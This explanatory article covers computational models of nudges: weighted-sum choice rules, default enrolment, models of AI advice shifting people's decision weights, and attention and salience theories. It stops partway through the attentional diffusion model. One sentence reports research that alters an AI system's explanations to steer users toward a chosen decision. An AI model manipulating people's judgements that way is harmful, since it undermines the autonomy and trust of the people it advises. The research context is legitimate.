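# How nudges change choices: computational models of decision weights, attention and persuasion

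## What a nudge is, and how a choice can be written as a weighted sum

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people do while leaving their options and incentives essentially the same. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and ticking a box in advance on a website. Governments and companies have widely adopted the idea since 2008. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered 184 papers from 2008 to 2021 that tested nudges in randomised field experiments. Most nudge research tests whether a nudge changes behaviour. A smaller literature, mostly from psychology and computer science, tries to model with equations what the nudge changes in the person choosing.

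### The definition

In *Nudge*, the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) gave the word its present sense, as a name for measures that steer people without compelling them. They define a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or greatly changing economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food or heavily taxing sweets is not.

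The definition uses a wider term, choice architecture, which means the arrangement in which people choose, including the order of the items, their labels, how prominent each one is, and the default, which is what happens if people do nothing. Whoever sets this arrangement is a choice architect, often without realising it. Thaler and Sunstein include doctors who describe treatments and people who design ballot papers. Their main illustration is an invented director of school meals called Carolyn, who learns that what children eat depends on where she puts the food. She has to choose some order. If she chose it at random, children at some schools would get worse lunches by chance. She could try to copy what the children would pick without her influence, but it is unclear what that would be, because their picks depend on the order. The book therefore claims that no design is neutral. This means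 that anyone modelling nudges has no un-nudged choice to use as a baseline and can only compare choices under different arrangements.

Thaler and Sunstein also define a nudge more loosely, as anything that changes the behaviour of Humans (real people) but would not affect Econs (the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks). Econs respond to a tax on candy but ignore the order in which a shop displays it. They acknowledge in a footnote that hiding the candy in a corner makes it slightly harder to find, and that this extra effort is in a sense an incentive. They still count such measures as nudges if the extra effort is small. How small is a matter of judgement, and Luo and colleagues point out that nobody has set a threshold.

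The word "nudge" has since taken on many meanings. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, complains that this gets in the way of any useful discussion. Luo and colleagues use "nudge" only for interventions that make an action easier and "sludge" for those that make it harder. Thaler and Sunstein's definition covers both, and most modelling work starts from it.

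### Automatic enrolment

The best-known real case involves the 401(k), an American retirement savings account that employers offer to their staff, with tax advantages and often an employer contribution. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied one such plan, at a large health care company, in a 2001 paper. *Defaults, nudges, and frames* (Schilbach, 2020), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes the design. Employees could join on any day by filling in a form or making a phone call, and the company added 50 cents to every dollar they saved, up to 6% of pay. In 1998 the company changed the default for new employees, enrolling them unless they opted out. The only other change was that new employees no longer had to wait a year before joining.

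After the default changed, participation among new hires rose from 49% to 86%, according to the review of the field in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues put the rise at 48 percentage points for new employees and 11 points across the whole company, fifteen months after the change. Their figure for new employees is larger than the 37-point rise in the review, presumably because it rests on a different comparison group. Either rise among new employees is large for a change of default.

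The default also affected how people invested. New recruits put 80% of their contributions into a money market fund, the plan's cautious default, and only 16% into stocks, whereas earlier recruits had put roughly 70% into stocks. Employees who had joined shortly before the change saved much as colleagues hired earlier did, even though they could have read the new default as the company's suggestion and copied it.

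Automatic enrolment can have a large effect on enrolment but a small effect on saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after the change with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income. The effect was small because people without the default caught up by raising their own contributions, many left the firm before the employer's money became fully theirs, and leavers cashed out 42% of their balances. Choi and colleagues warn that nine firms are a small sample. In the US, the SECURE 2.0 Act requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically.

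Schilbach lists several possible reasons the default worked: employees may not have known about the plan, may have taken the default as an endorsement, may have forgotten or not paid attention, or may have kept putting off a small chore. The rise from 49% to 86% is consistent with all of these. Distinguishing between them requires a description of the chooser detailed enough that each explanation leads to different predictions.

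### Scoring the options

The usual starting point is a weighted sum. A feature is a property on which options differ, such as price, taste or healthiness. A decision weight is the number by which a person multiplies a feature's value when scoring an option. The score of option A is then

S(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + wₙxₙ(A)

where each x is the value of a feature and each w is the weight on it. People do not always pick the higher-scoring option, so a second formula, the logistic rule, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

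P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Suppose a canteen offers pasta, with taste 8 and health 3, and salad, with taste 5 and health 7. A diner who puts a weight of 0.6 on taste and 0.4 on health scores the pasta at 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.0 and the salad at 3.0 + 2.8 = 5.8, and chooses the salad 45% of the time. The canteen then makes a change that leaves the dishes and their prices the same but leads the diner to weight taste and health equally, at 0.5 each. The pasta's score falls to 5.5, the salad's rises to 6.0, and the diner now chooses the salad 62% of the time.

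The ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between features. The pasta leads by three points on taste and trails by four on health, so the two dishes tie when the weight on health is three quarters of the weight on taste. The overall size of the weights sets how consistent the choices are. Multiplying both 0.6 and 0.4 by ten raises the pasta's lead from 0.2 to 2.0, so the diner takes the salad only 12% of the time. The weights that researchers estimate from real choices therefore need not add up to one.

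*The impact of interpretive and reductive front-of-pack labels on food choice*, an analysis of 11,244 choices among packaged foods, gives the standard justification for the logistic rule, which economists call random utility theory. The theory divides an option's worth to a person into a part the researcher can compute from the option's features and a part that looks random from outside because it consists of everything the researcher cannot observe. If the random parts are independent across options and all follow the same skewed distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the difference between any two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. With more than two options, the probability of choosing one is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options.

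Researchers estimate the weights by regression. They ask people to rate foods on taste and health, record their choices, and find the weights that best fit those choices. The weight on health can be close to zero. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of food and physical activity decision-making in male adolescents*, the average weight was 0.68 on taste and −0.04 on health, and the health weight was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

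Barakchian, Raja Beharelle and Hare (2021), in *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, ran a real version of the pasta and salad example. Twenty-three healthy young adults fasted for three hours, rated 180 foods for taste and health, and then chose between pairs, knowing that they would have to eat one of their choices at the end. They received a cue to consider healthiness before some choices and to choose naturally before others. On the natural trials, the fitted weight was 1.22 on the difference in taste and −0.02 on the difference in health. The health cue cut the weight on taste to 0.49 and raised the weight on health to 1.20. The pattern was slightly weaker but still present when the same people repeated the task four more times over two weeks.

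Two cautions apply. An instruction to think about health is much blunter than placing fruit at eye level. The regression also includes a separate term for the cue, which adds 1.52 to the log-odds of choosing the healthier food, so part of the effect may come from something other than a change in the weights. The fitted equation matched people's choices 72% of the time, well above chance.

### What an intervention might change

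There are at least five places where the canteen could have acted on the diner.

- It may have changed the weights, so that health simply counts for more; Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, model a computer's advice to a decision maker in this way, as an amount added to the person's weights.
- It may have directed attention, so that a diner who cared about health all along, but was not thinking about it at the counter, now takes it into account.
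- It may have made some of the thinking cheaper, for instance with a colour code that saves the diner from working out which dish is healthier.
- It may have changed the diner's beliefs, if a salad at the top of the menu looks like the kitchen's recommendation.
- It may have biased the choice before any deliberation began, giving the salad a head start that the pasta's merits then have to overcome.

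Persuasion, with which nudging overlaps, is an attempt to change what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them.

### Why a formula helps

Nudge designers have mostly worked without equations, relying on known biases and trial and error. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, argue that this makes design slow and error-prone, because a nudge's effect is often unclear until someone tries it. Luo and colleagues attribute this approach to the field's practical focus, which favours showing that an intervention has an effect over finding out why. *Nudges for Thinkers* (2024) attributes it to a poor theory of how people choose. It argues that the view of people as "cognitive misers", who think as little as they can get away with, is too naive to explain how and why a nudge could work.

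Informal theory can predict that people will eat more salad if the menu makes health salient, but not how much more or who will respond. Suppose a second diner cares much more about taste, with weights of 0.9 on taste and 0.1 on health, and the same intervention shifts the weights by the same amount, to 0.8 and 0.2. The salad gains 0.7 points on the pasta, as it did for the first diner, and the odds of choosing salad double for both. But the second diner started far from the tipping point, so their chance of choosing salad rises from 9% to 17%, an increase of 8 percentage points compared with 17 for the first diner. In the canteen's sales figures, the nudge would look about twice as strong for the first diner.

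The same puzzle appears in real data. In Madrian and Shea's company, the default had its largest effect on the lowest-paid workers, and Schilbach asks whether this is mechanical or whether poorer people are more prone to follow defaults. A mechanical explanation might be that fewer of them were enrolled before the default, which left more room for enrollment to rise. A table of percentages cannot distinguish these explanations, but a model with a starting position and a size of push at least lets researchers pose the question properly. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue more generally that no choice architecture intervention gives the same result everywhere, so evidence will accumulate only if researchers tie it to the underlying mechanisms.

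We can also use a formula to work out which explanations a given set of data can distinguish. Suppose the canteen left the diner's weights at 0.6 and 0.4 and gave the salad a flat bonus of 0.7 points. The diner would choose the salad over pasta 62% of the time, the same as if the weights had changed. Now suppose the alternative is a bean stew with taste 8 and health 7, which is as healthy as the salad and much tastier. Before any intervention, the diner picks the salad 14% of the time. That rises to 18% if the canteen changed the weights and 25% if it gave the salad a bonus. With enough diners, adding this one dish could in principle separate the two explanations.

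Other pairs of explanations are harder to tell apart. If the canteen had instead convinced the diner that the salad's healthiness was 8.75 rather than 7, that would also have added 0.7 points to the salad's score, whether the alternative was the pasta or the stew. Comparing the salad with more dishes would therefore not distinguish this belief from a flat bonus. To do that, researchers need data other than choices, such as what people say they believe, what they look at, or how long they take to decide.

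## The view that nudges change the weights directly

The simplest of the five explanations is that the canteen's change directly increases the weight people give to health, so the salad scores higher. Li and colleagues worked this idea out in detail for a different kind of nudge, the help an AI system gives people making a judgement. They treat this help as changing how much each piece of information counts. They were inspired by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, whose own model is based instead on the cost of thinking.

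Advice from a machine meets only one of Thaler and Sunstein's two definitions of a nudge. It meets the main one because it leaves the options and incentives unchanged and people can easily ignore it. It fails the looser one, under which a nudge affects Humans but not fully rational Econs, because an Econ would listen to an adviser that is usually right.

### Judging without help

The task is to decide whether a patient has diabetes from six features: gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, current blood glucose, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects sugar levels over recent months. Li and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. There is only one patient to score at a time, so the logistic rule gives the probability of answering "diabetes" directly:

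P(diabetes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆))

If the probability is above 50%, the model predicts the answer "diabetes".

People weigh the features differently, so the model uses a distribution of possible weights rather than one set. It starts with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight and updates these curves using the answers of a group who worked without help. The exact updated distribution is too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues use variational inference, which searches for the bell-shaped distribution closest to it. For a new person, the model averages the probability of "diabetes" over this distribution. If that person has already answered the case once, the model excludes every set of weights that would have produced the other answer and averages over the rest.

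The formula has no constant term, so a patient with the lowest possible value on every feature scores zero, and the model puts the chance of "diabetes" at 50% whatever the weights are. This affects what the model can represent once the machine starts to help.

### The shift under each kind of help

With an immediate recommendation, the machine gives its answer and its confidence, c, before the person has thought about the case. Each weight then changes from wᵢ to

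wᵢ + s · c · δᵢ

where s is +1 if the machine recommends "diabetes" and −1 if it recommends "no diabetes". The δs are the nudge. Li and colleagues estimate them separately for each person, and they require all of one person's δs to have the same sign. Positive δs describe someone who trusts the machine, and negative δs someone who distrusts it and leans the other way.

With a delayed recommendation, the person answers first and then sees the machine's answer, but not its confidence. The model uses the first answer to narrow down the person's weights, as above, and then adds one set of δs if the machine agrees with the person and another if it disagrees. The same-sign rule holds within each set.

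In the last condition the machine gives no recommendation. It only highlights the features that did most to produce its hidden answer. The equation here has a different form:

P(diabetes) = δ · P(using only the highlighted features) + (1 − δ) · P(using only the other features)

There is now a single δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far the highlighting draws the person towards the marked features.

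### The diabetes experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 285 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 202 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned people to four conditions: no help (53 people), immediate recommendation (50), delayed recommendation (53) and highlighting only (46). Everyone practised on five cases with feedback and then judged 30 patients. The machine was right 87% of the time, and in the highlighting condition it marked two of the six features.

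The distribution of weights came from the unaided group and predicted unaided answers with 67% accuracy. For each person in the other groups, the researchers fitted the δs on half of the cases and predicted the rest. They did the same with several standard machine-learning models, which were trained from scratch for each person. The table gives the results for two of them. Log loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the answers people chose, and a model that always gives 50% would score 0.693.

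| Form of help | Weight-shift model: accuracy (log loss) | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | 80.0% (0.435) | 75.3% (0.522) | 76.8% (0.533) |
| Delayed recommendation | 82.5% (0.413) | 80.9% (0.446) | 81.2% (0.472) |
| Highlighting only | 71.5% (0.563) | 72.8% (0.549) | 71.1% (0.617) |

The weight-shift model clearly outperforms logistic regression when the machine gives an immediate recommendation. It assigned a typical probability of about 65% to people's actual answers, against 59% for logistic regression. Its lead is smaller for delayed recommendations. For highlighting, it does slightly worse than logistic regression on both measures in the table, though it does better on a third, the F1 score.

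Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Li and colleagues called people who solved all three reflective and people who solved none intuitive. Immediate recommendations, and delayed recommendations that confirmed a person's first answer, had larger estimated effects on reflective people than on anyone else. Delayed recommendations that contradicted the first answer affected all groups about equally. Highlighting had a larger effect on intuitive people than on those who solved one or two puzzles. The paper's introduction contrasts the effect of highlighting on intuitive and reflective people, but that difference was not statistically significant.

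Li and colleagues suggest that careful thinkers follow the machine more because they noticed how good it was. But the result could also come from how the model measures influence. Nobody in the immediate condition gave unaided answers, so the model measures each person's δs relative to the average unaided judge. Someone who is better than average at spotting diabetes will agree with an accurate machine more often than the average judge would, and the model will count the extra agreement as influence. Similarly, a larger δ always makes a person more likely to keep a confirmed answer, so someone who never abandons one gets a large δ, even if they would have kept it without the machine.

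### Deference in disguise

Multiplying out the equation for immediate recommendations shows what the shift does to a given patient. The new score is

(w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆) + s · c · (δ₁x₁ + … + δ₆x₆)

The left-hand bracket is the unaided score. Feature values are never negative and the δs all have the same sign, so for every patient the right-hand bracket either has that sign or is zero. When it isn't zero, it raises a trusting person's score if the machine recommends "diabetes" and lowers it if the machine recommends "no diabetes". For a distrustful person it does the reverse.

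Simple deference has the same effect. Someone who defers keeps their old weights and adds a fixed amount to the score in the direction of the advice. The two accounts differ only in the size of this push, which is the same for every patient under deference but depends on the patient's feature values under the weight shift. Suppose two patients both start with a score of −0.5, a 38% chance of "diabetes". The machine recommends "diabetes" with confidence 0.9, and every δ is 0.5. Under the weight shift, if one patient's feature values add up to 2.4, the push is 1.08 points and the chance rises to 64%. If the other's add up to only 0.8, the push is 0.36 points and the chance rises to 47%.

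Researchers could in principle test for that difference, but the difference depends partly on how they code the features. If age runs from 0 for the youngest patient to 1 for the oldest, the model implies that advice has more effect on judgements of older patients. If they code age as youth, with 1 for the youngest, the model implies the opposite.

The difficulty comes from scoring a single case on features that cannot be negative. A choice between two dishes depends on the differences between their features, which can be positive or negative. If the diner in the canteen came to weight both taste and health 0.3 higher, the salad would gain 0.3 points on the pasta and lose 0.9 points to the bean stew. A flat bonus for the salad could not produce both changes. Dropping the same-sign rule would also help the diabetes model. A recommendation could then make glucose count for more and body mass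 index for less, which would pull a person towards the advice on some patients and away from it on others. The rule excludes such cases, but it lets each person's δs be read simply as trust or distrust.

The fairest comparison would therefore be with a model that has the same distribution of weights plus one fitted number for deference. Li and colleagues did not include such a model. Their model outperformed logistic regression, which shows that it helps to know how people judge without advice, but this is weak evidence that advice changes the weights.

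Other experiments on bare recommendations support some kind of deference. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed each of 377 people 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI system's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. They left it unchanged 79% of the time. On average, the verdict moved people most when it contradicted a firm opinion. People who had been almost sure that the person was under 21 raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32% after the opposite verdict. People who had been just below 50% moved by only 8 percentage points.

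A fixed push on the score predicts the reverse, because the logistic curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. A push of one point takes someone from 50% to 73%, but from 2.5% only to 6.5%. Kovach and colleagues found that averaging models predicted new answers better than a model that pushes the score. In one averaging model, the final belief after an "Over 21" verdict gives 70% weight to the person's own belief and 30% to a standard belief of 85%. This is partial deference, although Kovach and colleagues do not claim that people literally compute an average. The delayed-recommendation equation allows a larger shift after disagreement than after agreement, but it does not make the shift grow with the firmness of the person's first opinion.

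Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured the weights directly. In one experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers after seeing ten of each stranger's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. They decided first without help, then with an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then without help again. The bare prediction shrank the weight on every trait the researchers compared, by 64% on average, though the change was statistically significant for only three. This is what we would expect if people sometimes copied the prediction and ignored the traits. Once the prediction was gone, the weights did not differ significantly from their initial values.

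### Highlighting

The one-sign argument does not apply to the highlighting equation. The equation has no term for the machine's answer, which the judge never sees, so the push depends on what the highlighted features mean to the judge. Suppose the machine leans towards "diabetes" and highlights an older patient's age. A judge who wrongly believes that old age counts against diabetes will move away from the machine's answer. Deference cannot explain this shift. When the judge and the machine agree about which way each feature points, highlighting will usually have the same effect as a recommendation, so only cases where they disagree can distinguish the two.

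The equation itself has two flaws. Suppose the highlighted features and the other features each contribute 1 point to a patient's score. The unaided score is 2, which gives an 88% chance of "diabetes". With highlighting, the model averages two partial predictions of 73%, so the result is 73% whatever the value of δ. The model therefore implies that highlighting makes people less sure whenever all the evidence points the same way, and no value of δ describes a person who ignores the highlighting. The second flaw is the lack of a constant term. If the machine highlights a very low glucose reading, a person would take it as evidence against diabetes, but in the model a value near zero contributes almost nothing, and the partial prediction from the highlighted features stays near 50%. Either flaw may help to explain why the model did not clearly beat logistic regression in this condition.

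The highlighting equation also leaves the weights unchanged. It changes only which features enter the judgement, and Li and colleagues describe it as redirecting attention. So in the part of their framework that differs most clearly from deference, the nudge does not alter the weights.

Explanations with more detail than a highlight can change particular weights. In the lending experiment, some participants also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. The bars raised the weight on competitiveness by 240% and the weight on patience by 95%, and cut the weight on agreeableness by 45%, all in the direction of the explanation. The increases partly lasted after participants stopped seeing the bars, but the weight on agreeableness, which they had initially thought the most important trait, returned to its old level. Participants made 58% of decisions correctly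 with the bars and 63% without them, apparently because the bars led them to put too much weight on competitiveness.

In a second experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 property experts how much features such as a balcony add to the price of a flat. The experts' estimates changed by about €299 per square metre on average after they saw predictions with explanations, and by about €165 after predictions without explanations or no help. Their estimates moved further towards explanations that agreed with what they already believed.

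These weights do change, increasing for some features and decreasing for others. But in a prediction task, a weight is a belief about how a feature relates to the outcome, and an explanation is evidence about that relationship. A diner's weight on health reflects how much they care about it, which a machine's accuracy does not determine.

### Asking people to think about health

Laboratory studies of food choice are closer to the choices people make in the canteen. Two more experiments use roughly the same design as the one by Barakchian and colleagues, comparing people's weights when they choose naturally with their weights when told to focus on health.

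Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, scanned the brains of 36 people as they accepted foods or rejected them in favour of a neutral default food. They made the healthier choice 44% of the time when choosing naturally and 79% of the time when focusing on health. Focusing on health raised the weight on health from about zero (−0.0003) to 0.0121 and lowered the weight on taste from 0.0163 to 0.0044. Only the relative sizes of these weights matter, because their scale depends on the model's units. Telling people to focus on taste left the taste weight almost unchanged at 0.0167, presumably because they were already choosing by taste.

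In a money version of the same study, 49 people accepted or rejected ways of splitting a sum with an anonymous partner. When they focused on the partner's feelings, the weight they put on their own payoff fell from 0.0082 to 0.0037, and the weight on the partner's payoff rose from 0.0010 to 0.0059. People whose food choices changed more under instruction also tended to change more in the money task (a correlation of 0.52), even though the two sessions were on average 16 months apart. How far a person's choices shift on request seems to be partly a stable trait.

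An instruction may change more than the weights. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021), in *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction*, asked 50 people to choose foods naturally, while focusing on healthy eating, or while trying to reduce their desire for all food. Both instructions lowered the weight on taste by a similar amount, but the health instruction raised the weight on health much more than the other did. Both also made people require more evidence before deciding, and the instruction to reduce desire lowered the value of every food regardless of its taste or health.

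The same experiment recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which helps show whether the instructions change how people see the food or only how much its taste counts. An early signal tracked how tasty a food was, and the instructions did not detectably change it. A later signal, whose timing matched the build-up of evidence towards a choice, tracked taste only when people chose naturally. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson conclude that people still register the taste but keep it out of the decision, which is roughly what a lower weight means. This does not fit neatly with the earlier brain scans, in which the instructions changed how one region at the front of the brain represented taste and health, but not how another region represented a food's overall value. These scans are too slow to separate early from late stages of a decision, so the two results may describe different moments.

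Barakchian and colleagues provide evidence on how stable such weights are, since their participants repeated the task over five sessions. They fitted a diffusion model to both choices and response times. Under the health cue, the group's average weight on health stayed between 0.68 and 0.90 across the sessions, and its average weight on taste stayed near 0.3. In natural choice, the weight on taste ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 and the weight on health was close to zero.

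The results for individuals were more mixed. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when the differences between people persist from one session to the next and near 0 when they do not. How often a person chose the healthier food had a reliability of 0.81 in both conditions. The fitted weights were also fairly reliable under the health cue, at 0.84 for health and 0.70 for taste, but less so in natural choice, at 0.59 and 0.53.

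Barakchian and colleagues attribute this unreliability to the near-zero weight on health. Their model allows each feature to start influencing the decision at its own time, so a feature with little influence could have a low weight or could start too late to matter, and the model cannot separate these two explanations. The unreliability is a particular problem for the weight-shift view, because a shift is the difference between the nudged weight and the natural one, and the natural weight is harder to estimate. The reliability of the shift in the taste weight was only 0.54.

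In all of these studies, the experimenters asked participants for the shift they then measured. Barakchian and colleagues told participants in the health condition to choose the healthier food as often as they could, which is close to telling them the answer. Labels and shelf positions don't come with such an instruction. The studies do establish that the weights people show in their choices can change greatly within minutes, and that the weight on taste falls while the weight on health rises. If advice from a machine changed people's weights in a similar way, the δs would need mixed signs, which the same-sign rule forbids.

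### Prediction without a reason

The strongest argument for modelling nudges as weight shifts is practical. Li and colleagues' model needs very little data on each person because it starts from how people in general judge and has to learn only how far the advice moves each individual. In the delayed condition, its log loss was 0.430 with five training cases per person and 0.394 with 25, whereas logistic regression got much worse with fewer cases. A version with a single fixed set of weights, instead of a distribution, did worse than the full model, with a log loss of 0.514 with five cases. The results are also easy to interpret, since the model describes each person with a few numbers that a researcher can compare with other people's.

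For some purposes, an accurate forecast of people's choices is enough, without a theory of why it holds. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) aims to model how people respond to a machine's explanations and then alter the explanations to steer people toward a chosen decision.

The main limit is that a fitted δ describes a shift without explaining it. People might have changed their minds about which features matter, looked at different features, or copied the machine, and each of these could produce similar δs. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models one possible reason: an algorithm chooses which features a person may consider, and the person gradually learns how important those features are. The algorithm has to trade off informative features that the person does not yet understand against familiar ones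 that give better predictions today. This model implies that weights drift with experience. Li and colleagues treat each case separately, so their δs cannot represent that drift.

Without an explanation of why a nudge changes the weights, it is also hard to predict the effect of one nudge from that of another. Each of the three kinds of help needed its own equation and its own data, and the δs fitted for a recommendation can't be used to predict the effect of highlighting. A canteen manager who had fitted δs for a green label on the salad would know how much that label affected each diner, but could not use them to predict the effect of a larger label, or of the same label on the stew.

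## The view that nudges direct attention, and attention sets the weights

The canteen manager could predict more if the green label worked by drawing attention. On this view, the label does not change the diner's values. The weight researchers estimate from the diner's choices is an effective weight, meaning the weight a feature has in practice. Without the label, it can be lower than the weight the diner would endorse.

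### An attention factor between 0 and 1

A simple formula for this comes from Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, a survey of how economists model limited attention. Someone who is not fully attending to a feature perceives

perceived value = m · x + (1 − m) · d

where x is the true value, d is the value the person assumes without looking, and m is the attention factor. At m = 1 the person sees the truth, and at m = 0 the person goes entirely by the assumption.

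Suppose the diner's true weights on taste and health are both 0.6. Taste is hard to ignore, so it gets full attention, but health gets m = 2/3. The diner assumes every dish has a middling healthiness of 5. The pasta's true health of 3 then looks like 3.67 and the salad's 7 looks like 6.33, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.67. Multiplying that gap by 0.6 gives the same result as multiplying the true gap by 0.4. The assumed value drops out because it is the same for both dishes, so the effective weight is the true weight times m.

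This diner therefore behaves like the original one, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and picks the salad 45% of the time. If a label raised attention to health to 1, the pasta would score 4.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 and the salad 3.0 + 4.2 = 7.2, and the diner would pick the salad 65% of the time.

If the diner already assumes that salads score 7 and pasta 3, inattention does no harm and the label has no effect. An attention nudge should matter most when people's assumptions are wrong, or when they assume all the options are alike.

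The attention view also implies a ceiling of 65% for this diner, because m cannot exceed 1, whereas a shift in the weight itself has no such limit. Researchers cannot locate the ceiling from choices alone, because an effective weight of 0.4 could be a true weight of 0.6 with two-thirds attention or a true weight of 0.8 with half attention. To find it, they need a condition in which they can assume that people attend fully.

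Studies of hidden costs can measure attention by comparing people's response to a hidden cost with their response to the main price, which they do notice. If a shopper treats a $10 item with 70 cents of sales tax, added at the till, as if it cost $10.25, then m, the fraction of the tax the shopper takes into account, is about 0.35. Gabaix collected ten such measurements, which averaged 0.44. Attention was lowest where the hidden cost was small. It was 0.06 for sales tax on beer, which added about 4% to the price, and zero for shipping costs on iPods sold on eBay, which added 3%. For future petrol costs, worth 58% of the price of a car, it was 0.76. These estimates come from different goods and methods, and another study of petrol costs could not rule out full attention.

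There are two common explanations of where m comes from. In one, people perceive features with random error and sensibly hedge towards what they already assumed. Then

m = variance of the feature / (variance of the feature + variance of the error)

If the error variance is half the variance of healthiness across dishes, m is 2/3. A clearer label that halved the error variance would raise m to 0.8, and the diner would choose the salad 53% of the time. A manager who knew how legible each label was could use this calculation to predict the second label's effect from the first's.

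In the other explanation, which Gabaix calls sparsity, attention costs effort and people spend it where it matters. In the simplest version,

m = 1 − κ / (w²σ²), or 0 if that is negative

where κ is the cost of attention, w is the feature's true weight, and σ is how much the feature typically varies. People ignore a feature completely if it matters too little, as they apparently did with iPod shipping. Fitting a more flexible version to the ten measurements, Gabaix estimates that attention falls to zero when a hidden cost is below about 3% of the price.

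### What makes a feature stand out

In *The Economics of Attention*, a review of the psychology, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) distinguish "bottom-up" attention, which a stimulus triggers automatically, from "top-down" attention, which depends on goals, memories and beliefs. A bright label, for example, can attract bottom-up attention from someone with no interest in health. They add a third kind, driven by feelings such as boredom and curiosity. Gabaix's sparsity model describes only top-down attention, and he accepts that models like it cannot explain why people find it harder to attend to a tax change than to a funny story.

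Other theories tie attention to how the options compare. In the salience theory of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, a feature stands out when an option's value on it is far from the average of the available options, relative to the size of the numbers:

salience = |x − average| / (|x| + |average|)

The original formula can also include a small constant in the denominator, which gives the most salient feature extra weight. In Gabaix's version, the multipliers on an option's features add up to 1. With two features and a moderate distortion, the more salient one might get 2/3 and the other 1/3.

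Gabaix's example is a choice between two wines of quality 30 and 20. In a shop they cost $20 and $10, and in a restaurant they cost $60 and $50. The better wine costs $10 more in both places, so a fully attentive buyer who values a point of quality at a dollar is indifferent. In the shop, the better wine's price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14, and its quality has a salience of 5/55, or 0.09, so the buyer thinks about price and takes the cheaper wine. In the restaurant, the salience of the better wine's price falls to 5/115, or 0.04, so the buyer thinks about quality and takes the better wine.

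Focusing theory instead bases a feature's weight on its range across the options. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume that the weight rises with the difference between the best and worst options on that feature. They infer that people are too drawn to an option with one big advantage when the alternative has many small ones. Gabaix gives the example of a buyer who can pay $1,000 for a laptop now or make twelve monthly payments of $100. Each payment counts as a separate feature. If a $1,000 difference gets more than 1.2 times the weight of a $100 difference, the buyer chooses the monthly payments, which total $1,200.

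Kőszegi and Szeidl found no direct evidence for their exact formula, but they cite studies that fit the general idea. In one, university students predicted that their happiness would depend on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, but not on features that varied little, such as social life. The happiness of students already living there did not follow that pattern.

Neither theory immediately explains why the diner neglects health. The dishes differ by 4 points on health and only 3 on taste, and the diner's true weights are equal, so both theories imply that health should already get more attention. Kőszegi and Szeidl would answer that the menu's single health score is misleading, because the consequences of an unhealthy lunch are spread over many future days, each a separate feature with a tiny range, while the taste arrives all at once. A printed health score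 might then work by combining those consequences into one number. Their theory can't predict when this happens because it takes the list of features as given, and they acknowledge that framing may change the list.

The theories differ more clearly on what happens when the menu gets longer. Suppose the canteen adds a fried snack with taste 5 and health 1, which almost nobody orders.

- Under focusing, the range on health widens from 4 to 6 and the range on taste stays at 3. Health gets more weight, and the salad gains on the pasta.
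- Under salience theory, the average healthiness of the menu drops to 3.7. The pasta's 3 is now unremarkable, so its taste stands out instead. With multipliers of 2/3 and 1/3, the salad led the pasta by 1.0 points before the snack arrived, and now they tie.
- Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein have a model of "relative thinking", which Gabaix also describes, in which a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range. The salad's 4-point advantage counts for less, and it loses ground.

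Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016), in *Differences Attract*, tested focusing by adding an option that people did not choose but that widened the range on one feature. This changed choices among the other options, which fixed weights cannot explain. A choice architect can therefore steer people by adding options nobody wants. This stretches the definition of a nudge, since it changes the menu but not the options people consider.

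### Where people look

Placing fruit at eye level draws attention to an option, not to a feature. The attentional diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010, describes the effect of looking. It builds on the ordinary diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. While the diner looks at the salad, evidence for the salad builds up on average at a rate proportional to

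value of salad − θ · value of pasta

and while the diner looks at the pasta, at a rate proportional to

θ · value of salad − value of pasta

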